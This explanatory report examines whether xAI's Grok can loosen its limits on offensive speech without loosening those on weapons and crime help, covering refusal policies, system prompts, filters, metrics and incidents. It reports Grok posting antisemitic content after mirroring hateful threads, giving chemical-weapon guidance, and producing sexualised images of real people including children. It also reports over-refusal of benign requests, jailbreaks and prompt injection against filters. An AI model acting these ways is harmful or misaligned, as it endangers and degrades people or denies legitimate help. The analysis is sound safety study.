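# Loosening offensive-speech limits versus loosening hazardous-assistance limits in xAI's Grok

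## What are the two limits, and how does a developer set them?

Grok is a family of AI chatbots from xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that has used the name SpaceXAI since 2026. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training will readily produce insults, so developers add limits. xAI wants Grok to speak freely on controversial and offensive subjects but refuse to help with weapons and serious crime.

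That position assumes that there are two kinds of limit and that a developer can change one without changing the other. Offensive-speech limits are the rules and training that stop a model from producing crude, insulting, sexual or politically provocative content. Hazardous-assistance limits are those that stop it from giving practical help with weapons, serious crime or other severe harm.

### A joke and a weapon

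A cautious chatbot may refuse to write a vulgar joke about a president and refuse to give practical help with making a chemical weapon in nearly the same words, but for very different reasons.

Any harm from the joke comes from its words, which may offend a reader or attack someone's dignity, and people disagree sharply about how much that should count against a joke. Instructions for the weapon can be dry and courteous and still be harmful, because they let the reader do something he could not do before. xAI describes this worry in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which states that without safeguards, advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" who seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or cyber weapons.

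Tone is therefore a decent way to judge whether a joke is offensive, but it is almost no help in judging whether an answer about a weapon is hazardous. A model could explain something dangerous in the style of a school textbook, or refuse the request with a string of obscenities.

Hazardous requests are also harder to recognise than swearing, because the user's purpose isn't visible on the page. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, xAI acknowledges that a model has little context and often cannot tell malign intent from curiosity. The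 company's approach is to refuse requests where the intent to do serious harm is clear. A few requests fall under both limits, such as one for a threatening message to a named neighbour, which is abusive and, in most places, a crime.

### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer can set the limits in four places: the training data, post-training, the system prompt and an input filter. Changes to the training data or post-training alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. A system prompt or an input filter is added around the model without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, also distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that operate once the model is in use.

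**Training data.** A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched every document for a list of biology terms and, in the strictest version, removed every match, about 8% of the main training set. The resulting models did poorly on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to bioweapons, with no visible loss in other abilities. The knowledge remained hard to restore through 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, which makes filtering a durable hazardous-assistance limit. However, the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the conversation, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough proxy for danger.

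Data filtering does much less to limit offensive speech. *Deep Ignorance* compares its results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models *less* robust to misuse after safety training. One of those earlier works, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), added text from the notoriously abusive forum 4chan to the training set. The raw model grew more toxic but became easier to detoxify afterwards, apparently because its internal representation of toxicity was clearer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, but rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. This conjecture fits the results so far, and it implies that a developer cannot expect data filtering to move both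 limits in the same way.

xAI says that it classifies Grok 4's training data for quality and safety. It does not list what it removes.

**Post-training** follows the first pass over general text and teaches a model how to behave as an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. Most of a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from this stage. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, then reinforcement learning on benign and harmful requests together. The benign requests matter because a model rewarded only for refusing would tend to refuse everything.

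A developer can move either limit through post-training. Both limits then depend on the same weights, so training aimed at one may also shift the other, an effect this report calls spillover. Researchers have documented a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad or norm-breaking examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model reads before the user's message. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon to change either limit, for example by adding one line that permits crude humour and another that forbids help with weapons. xAI reports that putting its refusal policy into Grok 4's system prompt greatly reduced how often the model answered harmful requests. The instructions work only while they are in the prompt, and only as well as the model follows them. A model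 that follows them well can also be easier to misuse, because a system prompt can encourage harm. In xAI's automated audit using system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of the scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributes the rise to the newer model's better obedience to system prompts.

The input filter is a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks certain kinds before the model answers. For Grok 4.1, it covers topics such as biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so it does not affect requests for a vulgar joke about a president. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports separate results for the filter and the model. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and, to two decimal places, none for restricted chemistry. The model itself, tested on a different and much broader set of harmful requests,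 answered 5% to 7% of them, depending on its configuration. A good score for one is no evidence about the other. The card does not report how often the filter blocks legitimate chemistry questions by mistake, which is also needed to judge the filter.

How a limit can fail depends on whether it is trained into the model, written in the prompt or applied by a separate filter. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's prompt and filter, and can often train away the refusals too. This is one reason the *International AI Safety Report* describes models with downloadable weights as harder to safeguard. Even when the developer keeps the weights private, protection can differ between products. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions input filters on "some deployment surfaces", so the same model may run without them in some products.

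### Two errors, and why one number hides them

A model can go wrong in two directions. Over-refusal is refusing a request that is harmless or legitimate. Harmful compliance is giving real help with a request that the model should have refused. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests
- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered ÷ all requests that call for refusal

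Take an invented test with 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 1,000 that it should answer, and three invented models.

| Model | Refuses, of the 1,000 it should refuse | Refuses, of the 1,000 it should answer | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 990 | 400 | 1% | 40% | 69.5% |
| Loose | 300 | 10 | 70% | 1% | 15.5% |
| Well-separated | 980 | 20 | 2% | 2% | 50% |

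The last column is the least useful, although it is the one people tend to quote. A model that decided whether to refuse by tossing a coin would also score 50%, the same as the best model in the table.

Suppose the 1,000 answerable requests are all crude jokes and political provocations, and the other 1,000 are all requests for help with weapons. Calling the first group "answerable" is a policy choice, and some developers would choose differently. The strict model's developer loosens it, and overall refusals fall from 1,390 to 1,200, or 60% of requests. Two different changes could produce that rate. The model may now answer 190 more of the jokes and provocations, which would cut over-refusal from 40% to 21% and put nobody in more danger. Or it may now help with 190 more weapons requests, which would raise harmful compliance from 1% to 20%.

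Published refusal scores can combine the two limits. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives each model one score for 166 prompts across 32 categories that chatbots typically refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, not including weapons, where refusing raises the score. Grok 4 scored 51.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.34. Grok 4 was clearly more willing to answer, but the score doesn't show whether it was more willing to write offensive jokes or to give hazardous help. A high refusal rate can also be misleading. On *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of all prompts and 91.7% of the benign ones, so its high overall rate partly reflects refusals of harmless requests.

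Better measures count both kinds of error. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity requests, adds the share of permitted requests that a model answers to the share of risky ones that it refuses, then subtracts one. On that formula, the invented models score 0.59 (strict), 0.29 (loose) and 0.96 (well-separated), and the coin-tosser scores zero. But the formula treats a refused joke and a weapons answer as equally bad, so reporting the two rates separately is still more informative than reporting their sum.

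All three invented models have real counterparts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights. On one of their benchmarks, Llama-3-8B was strict, with 11.12% over-refusal and 0.30% harmful compliance. DeepSeek-R1-7B was loose (0.26% and 29.71%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%). Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless requests and complying with 11.70% of harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), so how often a model refuses harmless requests is almost no help in predicting how often it complies with harmful ones.

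That result supports only cautious conclusions. Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models and did not test the effect of loosening a model's limits. Their label for unsafe answers covers discriminatory text as well as other harmful content, so their harmful compliance rate mixes the two limits. The two AI judges they used to grade the answers also often disagreed about harmful compliance.

Measuring the two limits separately requires scores broken down by subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports refusal rates for 14 categories of harm, and the rates vary widely within a single model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17% of defamation requests and 92% of violent-crime requests. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined every request in several of the most severe categories but only 50% of those in the indiscriminate-weapons category. A single average for either model would hide these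 differences.

### What "separable" can mean

The question is whether loosening Grok's offensive-speech limits also loosens its hazardous-assistance limits. People who call the two limits "separable" may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the two limits are *separable on paper*, meaning that someone can write one policy that is permissive about speech and another that is strict about dangerous help, without contradiction. xAI tries to do this with its stated aim of refusing clear criminal intent "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". The developer also has to decide which policy takes precedence for requests like the threat to the neighbour, but can settle that when drafting the policies.

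*Separable in the product* means that the chatbot people use, with its system prompt and filters in place, can follow both policies. Only the result matters, so the product passes even if the model would give dangerous help, as long as a filter reliably stops the request first.

The two limits are *separable in training* if training a model on one leaves its behaviour on the other unchanged. This is the strongest claim, and it fails if there is spillover from one limit to the other.

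A product can pass a safety test even if training the model to be cruder also made it more likely to give dangerous help. Suppose that this training raises the share of harmful biology requests the model complies with from 2% to 20%. The developer then adds a filter in front of the model, and the filter misses 3% of such requests, the rate xAI reported for Grok 4.1. If the filter and the model fail independently, the product gives dangerous help in 3% of 20% of cases, or 0.6%, which is less than the 2% before the training, when there was no filter. That assumption is generous, since an oddly worded request may well get past both.

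The direct way to test the training claim is to train a model only on crude or provocative examples and measure its harmful compliance before and after, with the same system prompt and no filter. Outsiders can seldom do this with Grok because they lack the weights. They can test the chatbot as xAI serves it, and xAI itself evaluated Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt in place. A low rate of dangerous answers under those conditions suggests that the product's offensive-speech limits can be loosened without loosening its hazardous-assistance limits, but it does not show whether the rate would stay low without the prompt.

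## What has xAI said Grok should say and should refuse?

xAI launched Grok on 3 November 2023 with a promise to answer more than its rivals would. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company described a chatbot in the spirit of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction series, with "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". As a policy this has an obvious hole, because other systems reject vulgar jokes and weapons requests alike. Read literally, the promise loosens both limits.

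The company has toned down its pitch since then. When it launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it presented the model mainly as a tool for coding and office work, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, and Musk boasted that the model was "maximally truth-seeking". As for what Grok should refuse, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a draft safety framework from February 2025, commits the company to training Grok to refuse help with "highly injurious malicious use". Over the next sixteen months xAI reworded that commitment several times, and each rewording changed which answers would count as failures.

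### The basic refusal policy

xAI published the final version of the draft in August 2025 as the *Risk Management Framework*. Under its "basic refusal policy", xAI (2025) trains and instructs its public models to refuse any request that shows "clear intent" to commit a crime that could seriously hurt other people. The Grok 4 model card, from the same month, words this slightly differently, referring to "severe, imminent harm" and giving violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking as examples.

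xAI then dropped the second condition from the model cards. For Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it described the policy as refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law", and it used the same words for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. At least on paper, this wording has Grok refuse a wider range of requests. For example, someone who wants help dodging a train fare intends to break the law but threatens nobody with severe harm.

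Both cards add that Grok should do this "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". This is the closest the cards come to a promise about speech. The phrase covers a question about immigration, which is controversial, but doesn't clearly cover a request for an obscene limerick, which is merely rude. xAI publishes a figure for Grok's refusals of harmful requests, but the cards for Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20 report no over-refusal rate, so readers can't use them to check whether Grok avoids over-refusing.

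xAI also has an acceptable use policy, which binds the people who use Grok and not the model itself. It bars the sexualisation of children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). The company's terms of service, meanwhile, warn that Grok may produce "sexual situations", and its documents forbid using Grok for "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* recounts. Musk's own standard for images was that Grok should allow the nudity of imaginary adults that an R-rated film would. These documents draw much the same line as the refusal policy, with adult material on one side and harm on the other. But a rule for users stops nothing at the moment of the request. That work falls to the model, its prompt and its filters.

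### The prompt that lifted one limit

In 2025 xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to make theirs public, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI says the collection contains the prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account that replies to people on Musk's social network, X.

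The clearest statement of the two-limit design is in a Grok 4.1 prompt dated 24 December 2025, preserved in an outside archive kept by elifuzz (2026). A second outside copy, on the documentation page *Grok 4.1 Beta*, has the same wording. The prompt opens with core policies, the first two of which bar Grok from helping "users who are clearly trying to engage in criminal activity" and from giving "overly realistic or specific assistance" with crime in role-play and hypotheticals. After a short proviso, the last policy reads, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content."

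xAI wrote the offensive-speech limit as a default that others could tighten and the crime rule as fixed. The permission for offensive speech applies only "if not specified outside" the block, so an operator who wanted a polite Grok could add a line against swearing, and the model should obey it. The core policies outrank everything else in the prompt. Grok should follow other instructions, "even if they are unintuitive", so long as they don't break those policies, which means an operator could not add a line to make it help with burglary.

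The Grok 4.20 prompt in the same archive, dated 17 February 2026, no longer includes the proviso and states that there are no restrictions on adult sexual or offensive content. Yet it also contains several such restrictions. Grok must not "substantiate or even 'steelman' slurs or tropes" about any group (to steelman is to make the best case for something). It must not blatantly endorse a political party, should read ambiguous requests as non-sexual, and must decline when a user explicitly asks for sexual content about a minor. The prompt doesn't explain how to reconcile "no restrictions" with the ban on defending slurs. The most likely reading is that Grok may be obscene and insulting but should not argue that a slur is true, a sensible distinction that the prompt never states.

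It is unclear whether xAI kept the permission after that. The February prompt is the newest one for Grok in elifuzz's archive, although xAI has since released Grok 4.5 and 4.6. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That suggests xAI was no longer maintaining its collection, but it is only a passing remark. The collection had gaps even when it was active. Willison found that one of the prompt lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 had never appeared in the published history. He thought this was because xAI published the prompts manually, and he urged it to automate the process.

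A permission written into a prompt can also cancel other instructions, but the model may still be reluctant because of its post-training, and the permission doesn't affect a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. The December prompt shows that xAI could set the two limits separately in a written policy, one loose and one strict, but it doesn't show how well the model followed that policy.

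### Heightened safeguards and the 1-in-20 ceiling

In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to go beyond its basic policy and apply "heightened safeguards" to any request with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of leading to large-scale violence, terrorism, CBRN weapons or a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. xAI said it would focus on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

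In practice, the heightened safeguards mostly covered biology and chemistry. xAI worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, to identify five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. AI filters monitor conversations for those topics and return a brief refusal when they find a match. Because the filters respond to the subject, they should apply even when a user gives no reason for asking.

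xAI took fewer precautions against other weapons. It judged that its models added little to nuclear and radiological risk, since the sensitive information is secret and governments guard the materials. It relied on the basic refusal policy for cyberattacks because it judged that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional.

xAI described two exceptions. It might give vetted users, such as safety auditors, answers that others could not get, and it might let Grok answer if the information was "already readily and easily available", for instance through an internet search. The second exception is hard to reconcile with xAI's warning in the framework that a model could "automate knowledge compilation", meaning gather and order facts that are hard to use while they are scattered. Even if each fact were one search away, a model that assembled them would still save a weapon-maker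 a great deal of work.

The framework's only numerical threshold for this was that, before deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio. The benchmark also included benign biology and chemistry questions, but xAI set no limit on how many of those a system could refuse, so a system that refused every question would have passed.

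xAI (2025) kept the number when it replaced the framework on 30 December 2025 with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The main change on this subject came from a new Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose definition of catastrophic risk xAI adopted. In the revision that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) changed much more.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
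|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy: decline clear intent to engage in | crime that risks severe harm to others | the same | "criminal or dual-use activity" |
| Trigger for heightened safeguards | foreseeable risk of mass violence, CBRN weapons or major cyberattacks | the same | a prompt that shows intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction |
| Scale of harm in focus | over 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | no figure |
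| Exception for readily available information | yes | yes | no |
| Ceiling on answers to restricted queries | under 1 in 20 | under 1 in 20 | no figure |

The new wording of the basic policy is odd, because dual-use activity includes vaccine research and ordinary network security. A model that declined it would over-refuse widely and break the promise in the April 2026 card, so the wording is probably loose drafting. The new trigger for heightened safeguards may matter more, because it depends less on the risk of the request and more on the intent of the user. The subject of the request still matters, though. xAI's example is a request to enable or inform the synthesis of common chemical warfare agents, which Grok should refuse for its subject alone, and filters for CBRN topics remain on the list of safeguards.

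xAI has replaced the ceiling with a promise to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", after weighing risk tiers and safety margins for which it gives no figures. Outsiders could not have verified the old number because they never had the benchmark, but a published answer rate of 8% would clearly have breached the ceiling. A breach of the new promise is much harder to show, because xAI itself judges what is acceptable.

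The revision is stricter on cyberattacks than the version it replaced. xAI now accepts that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, and no longer relies on its own models being too weak to do so. It lists refusal training, moderation filters and monitoring as defences.

### What the "clear intent" test lets through

A chemistry student, a novelist and a would-be poisoner can all type the same request. A model that sees only the request must either refuse all three or help all three. Under xAI's test, Grok should answer, so it would refuse the poisoner only if he revealed his purpose. A careless or boastful criminal might do so, but one who gave it a little thought would leave his purpose out.

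xAI appears to have seen the problem, because a longer set of instructions for Grok 4 has a middle course. A GitHub user, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy that dates from December 2025 or earlier. It lists twelve kinds of forbidden activity, from child abuse material to CBRN weapons, and sorts requests roughly as follows:

- If the request shows clear intent to do one of these things, Grok should not answer.
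- If it is a general question about one of them, Grok should give "a high-level answer without actionable details".
- If it shows no such intent, as with a story about chemical warfare, Grok should answer.

The second rule partly addresses users who hide their purpose behind a general question, because they should get an overview but no working instructions. But applying it takes a different skill, since the model has to judge how much an answer would help a criminal, whoever is asking. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports training of this sort for "certain domains", which it doesn't name. It cites work on safe completions, a method that rewards a model for keeping its answer safe rather than for correctly guessing whether the user is dangerous.

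The same copy ties the two limits closely together. It tells Grok to assume good intent, treat users as adults and not "moralize or lecture the user if they ask something edgy". It also allows fictional adult sexual content to be dark or violent. These lines loosen limits on speech, but the presumption of good intent applies to every request, including those about crime. It also applies where the two limits overlap, as in the instruction not to infer from certain youthful descriptions that a person is under age. That instruction is harmless in a conversation about homework, but in a sexual one, wrongly treating a minor as an adult can produce some of the most serious material on the forbidden list.

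Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, made this point more generally in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. She said that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" faces a harder problem with more grey areas. A chatbot that refuses all sexual requests, for example, never has to estimate anyone's age. Her argument is about sexual content and applies poorly to weapons, because allowing sexual jokes doesn't create new borderline chemistry requests.

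The test has another weakness as a measure. To measure refusals for the Grok 4 card, xAI wrote thousands of harmful queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes, which are the requests the policy is best suited to catch. The very low answer rates that xAI reported in August 2025 are therefore little evidence of how Grok handles harmful requests in which the user's criminal intent is not clear.

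### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, wondered in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* whether xAI's queries were unrealistic, perhaps "only including queries that directly say they want to do harm". He had tried Grok 4 shortly after xAI published the framework, and what he saw did not match the reported scores.

Stein-Perlman's main objection to the 1-in-20 ceiling was that it averages over a fixed list of questions. Users can try jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and he argued that the average is irrelevant once someone finds one that always works. xAI had also not said whether the ceiling applied with or without jailbreaks. The Grok 4.1 input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20% when xAI added a prompt-injection attack, meaning text planted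 to override the system's instructions. The second rate is four times the ceiling, although the filter is only one layer of the system. Stein-Perlman wanted xAI to red-team its safeguards by having people attack them, and to plan how it would detect and respond to new attacks.

Even without jailbreaks, an average also doesn't show whether the failures are spread across all restricted questions or concentrated in a few. An answer rate of 5% might mean that every restricted question has a 1-in-20 chance of being answered. If those chances were independent, someone who asked 14 such questions would more likely than not get at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). The same rate might instead mean that Grok always refuses 95% of the questions and always answers the other 5%, which would leave a small set of subjects with no protection. The two systems need different repairs, but the ceiling doesn't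 distinguish between them.

Stein-Perlman considered misuse a fairly small problem in the framework, partly because anyone Grok refused could use a model with downloadable weights instead. He was harsher about the threshold for loss of control, under which xAI would deploy a model that lied on fewer than half the questions in a test of honesty under pressure, and about xAI's security claims, which he did not find credible. These criticisms are stronger than his point about downloadable models, which is more debatable because it assumes that those models are about as capable as Grok.

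AI Lab Watch republished the post a week after it first appeared, noting that it had heard no disagreement and that xAI had not replied. Some of xAI's later changes address the post's criticisms, whether or not it prompted them. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to red-team its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk. The June 2026 framework adds monitoring after release and expert red-teaming. It no longer includes the honesty threshold, or the 1-in-20 ceiling that AI Lab Watch had criticised as inadequate but called "on the right track".

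### How xAI trained the voice

Much less is public about how Grok got its manner. In spring 2025, xAI asked employees on its human data team, who prepare and grade training material, to sign a waiver pledging to work with profane and sexual content. The company warned them that they would see "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the *Washington Post*. Workers told Business Insider that they had come across explicit material on the job, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

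Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire*, a second-hand account, reports that staff said they had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files to refine the model. For Project Rabbit, which was meant to improve Grok's conversation, they transcribed users' chats, many of them sexual. One branch of the project dealt with adult themes, and another, called Fluffy, was supposed to teach Grok to talk with children.

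These accounts show that explicit material passed through xAI's training operation, but not what the model learned from it. A company can use an obscene chat as an example of what to imitate or what to refuse, or just to train speech recognition, and each use would affect the model's limits differently.

xAI created part of Grok's voice with prompts alone, without training. Its website exposed the prompts behind several Grok characters, including a romantic anime companion and a conspiracy theorist, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One prompt described the model as having "an ELEVATED and WILD voice". If a character is outrageous only because of its prompt, it has the same weights as the sober version of Grok, so the question of spillover in training doesn't arise for that character.

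When xAI launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models grading the answers. The same broad process therefore shaped both personality and safety behaviour, in the same weights. xAI did not explain how the grading balanced humour against safety, or whether it rewarded any crude answers.

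The gaps extend well beyond Grok 4.1. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave xAI zero on all 20 of its indicators about training data. Among other things, xAI had not disclosed who produced its human-made data or what instructions it gave them. Without those instructions, outsiders can't tell whether xAI taught edginess and refusals separately.

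xAI states in all three versions of its framework that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data", as a by-product of ordinary post-training. If so, some of Grok's hazardous-assistance limit comes from the same general training that shapes how it speaks, and changing how it speaks could unintentionally weaken that limit. There is reason to doubt how strong this tendency is, since xAI admits in the Grok 4 card that earlier generations of Grok showed "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

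## What went wrong on the offensive-content side?

Grok failed publicly with offensive content twice in about six months. On 8 July 2025, its account on X posted antisemitic and violent messages. Around the start of 2026, the same account published an enormous number of sexualised images of real people, including children. The July posts fit fairly well under offensive speech, but the images are much harder to classify.

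### The posts of 8 July 2025

Musk had complained about Grok's answers and in June suggested retraining it, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The week before the posts, he announced an update and promised that users would notice the difference immediately, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’*.

On 8 July, Grok's account made insinuations about people with Ashkenazi Jewish names and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact quotes a post that recommended a response "through camps and worse" and praised that response as total. By about 6 p.m. Eastern time, the account was calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". An hour later it announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a check on finished replies rather than a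 change to the model. But a chatbot's description of its own engineering is poor evidence, and xAI soon gave a different cause for the posts.

Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that a change to Grok's standing instructions had broken something that used to work.

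xAI's fuller account came on 12 July, in a statement from the Grok account that Willison (2025) reproduced. The company had run ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt, typically one line at a time, to see when the bad behaviour stops. It blamed three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
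- It should reply like a human, keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" to be engaging. xAI said they also led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

Only the first instruction permits Grok to offend. The other two are about fitting in with the conversation, which is probably harmless in a friendly thread, but a model that copies the tone of a hateful thread will produce hatred. This fits Musk's remark about compliance, except that a hateful enough thread could have this effect without anyone deliberately manipulating Grok. xAI did not publish how much each line contributed or whether any of them could have caused the posts alone, so it is unclear how far the permission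 to offend was to blame.

An over-compliant model might also answer dangerous requests as readily as it joins in with bigoted ones. In the same week as the July posts, users reported that Grok 4 had given chemical-weapon guidance when simply asked for it. But the posts came from Grok 3, the previous model, so the two events don't show that one model failed in both ways for the same reason.

### Would another model have posted the same things?

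Outsiders could not easily check xAI's explanation. On 10 July Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, used xAI's published prompts to guess at possible causes, including a line that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI instead blamed lines that it had never put in its public collection.

Willison also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it "very credulous" to attribute the episode to a prompt update. Bicking argued that a tweak to the system prompt can't push other models into racism, Nazism and thoughts of rape. According to the post, even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, the fact that it could do so suggests that xAI takes a much looser approach to safety than other companies.

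The objection is compatible with the ablations. xAI reports that Grok misbehaved with the three lines and stopped without them, while Bicking predicts that a rival model would stay civil either way. If both are right, the lines triggered the posts, but only because Grok's training had left it prone to respond to them like that. Removing the lines would then stop the posts, but Grok could still respond the same way to another badly worded prompt.

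Neither xAI nor Bicking published results for a rival model. "Can't" is probably too strong, since a determined operator can get offensive text out of many models. Bicking's point is still good, because the three lines were requests only for candour, a matching tone and an engaging reply, and a well-trained model should be able to provide those without praising death camps.

A smaller incident the following week gives his view some support. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). The newer model had reached the same result through a web search rather than a hateful thread. xAI again changed the prompts. But in at least one case, a related fault in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, xAI accepted that rewording the prompt was not enough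 and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

The July posts show a failure in the product, in which xAI loosened Grok's manner and got speech it said it did not want. They provide little evidence about separating the two limits through training, because the change xAI blamed was in the prompt.

### The sexualised images

In August 2025, a month after the posts, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material, according to TechSpot. In December, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users. People began asking the Grok account to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly.

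Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *New York Times*).

The best-known estimate of how many images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. Musk sued the group in 2023, so far without success. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI tools, it classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and identified 101 as sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and Conger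 and colleagues. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

The sample is large enough that chance could move the 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction, so the definition of a sexualized image matters far more. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Even an ordinary beach picture could count. The group also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so 3 million is not a count of abusive images. The figure for children rests on only 101 pictures, so the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

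Two other counts used different methods. The *Times* used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images from the start of the surge.

| | Dates | What it counted | Share of images | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
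| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | no figure |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 0.5% were sexualised images of children |

The three shares differ about as much as expected, given their definitions. The two figures for children are also compatible, because Bouchaud counted every image of an apparently young person, sexual or not. Even the lowest estimate, from the *Times*, comes to 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

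All three counts cover only the account's public posts. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### What xAI changed

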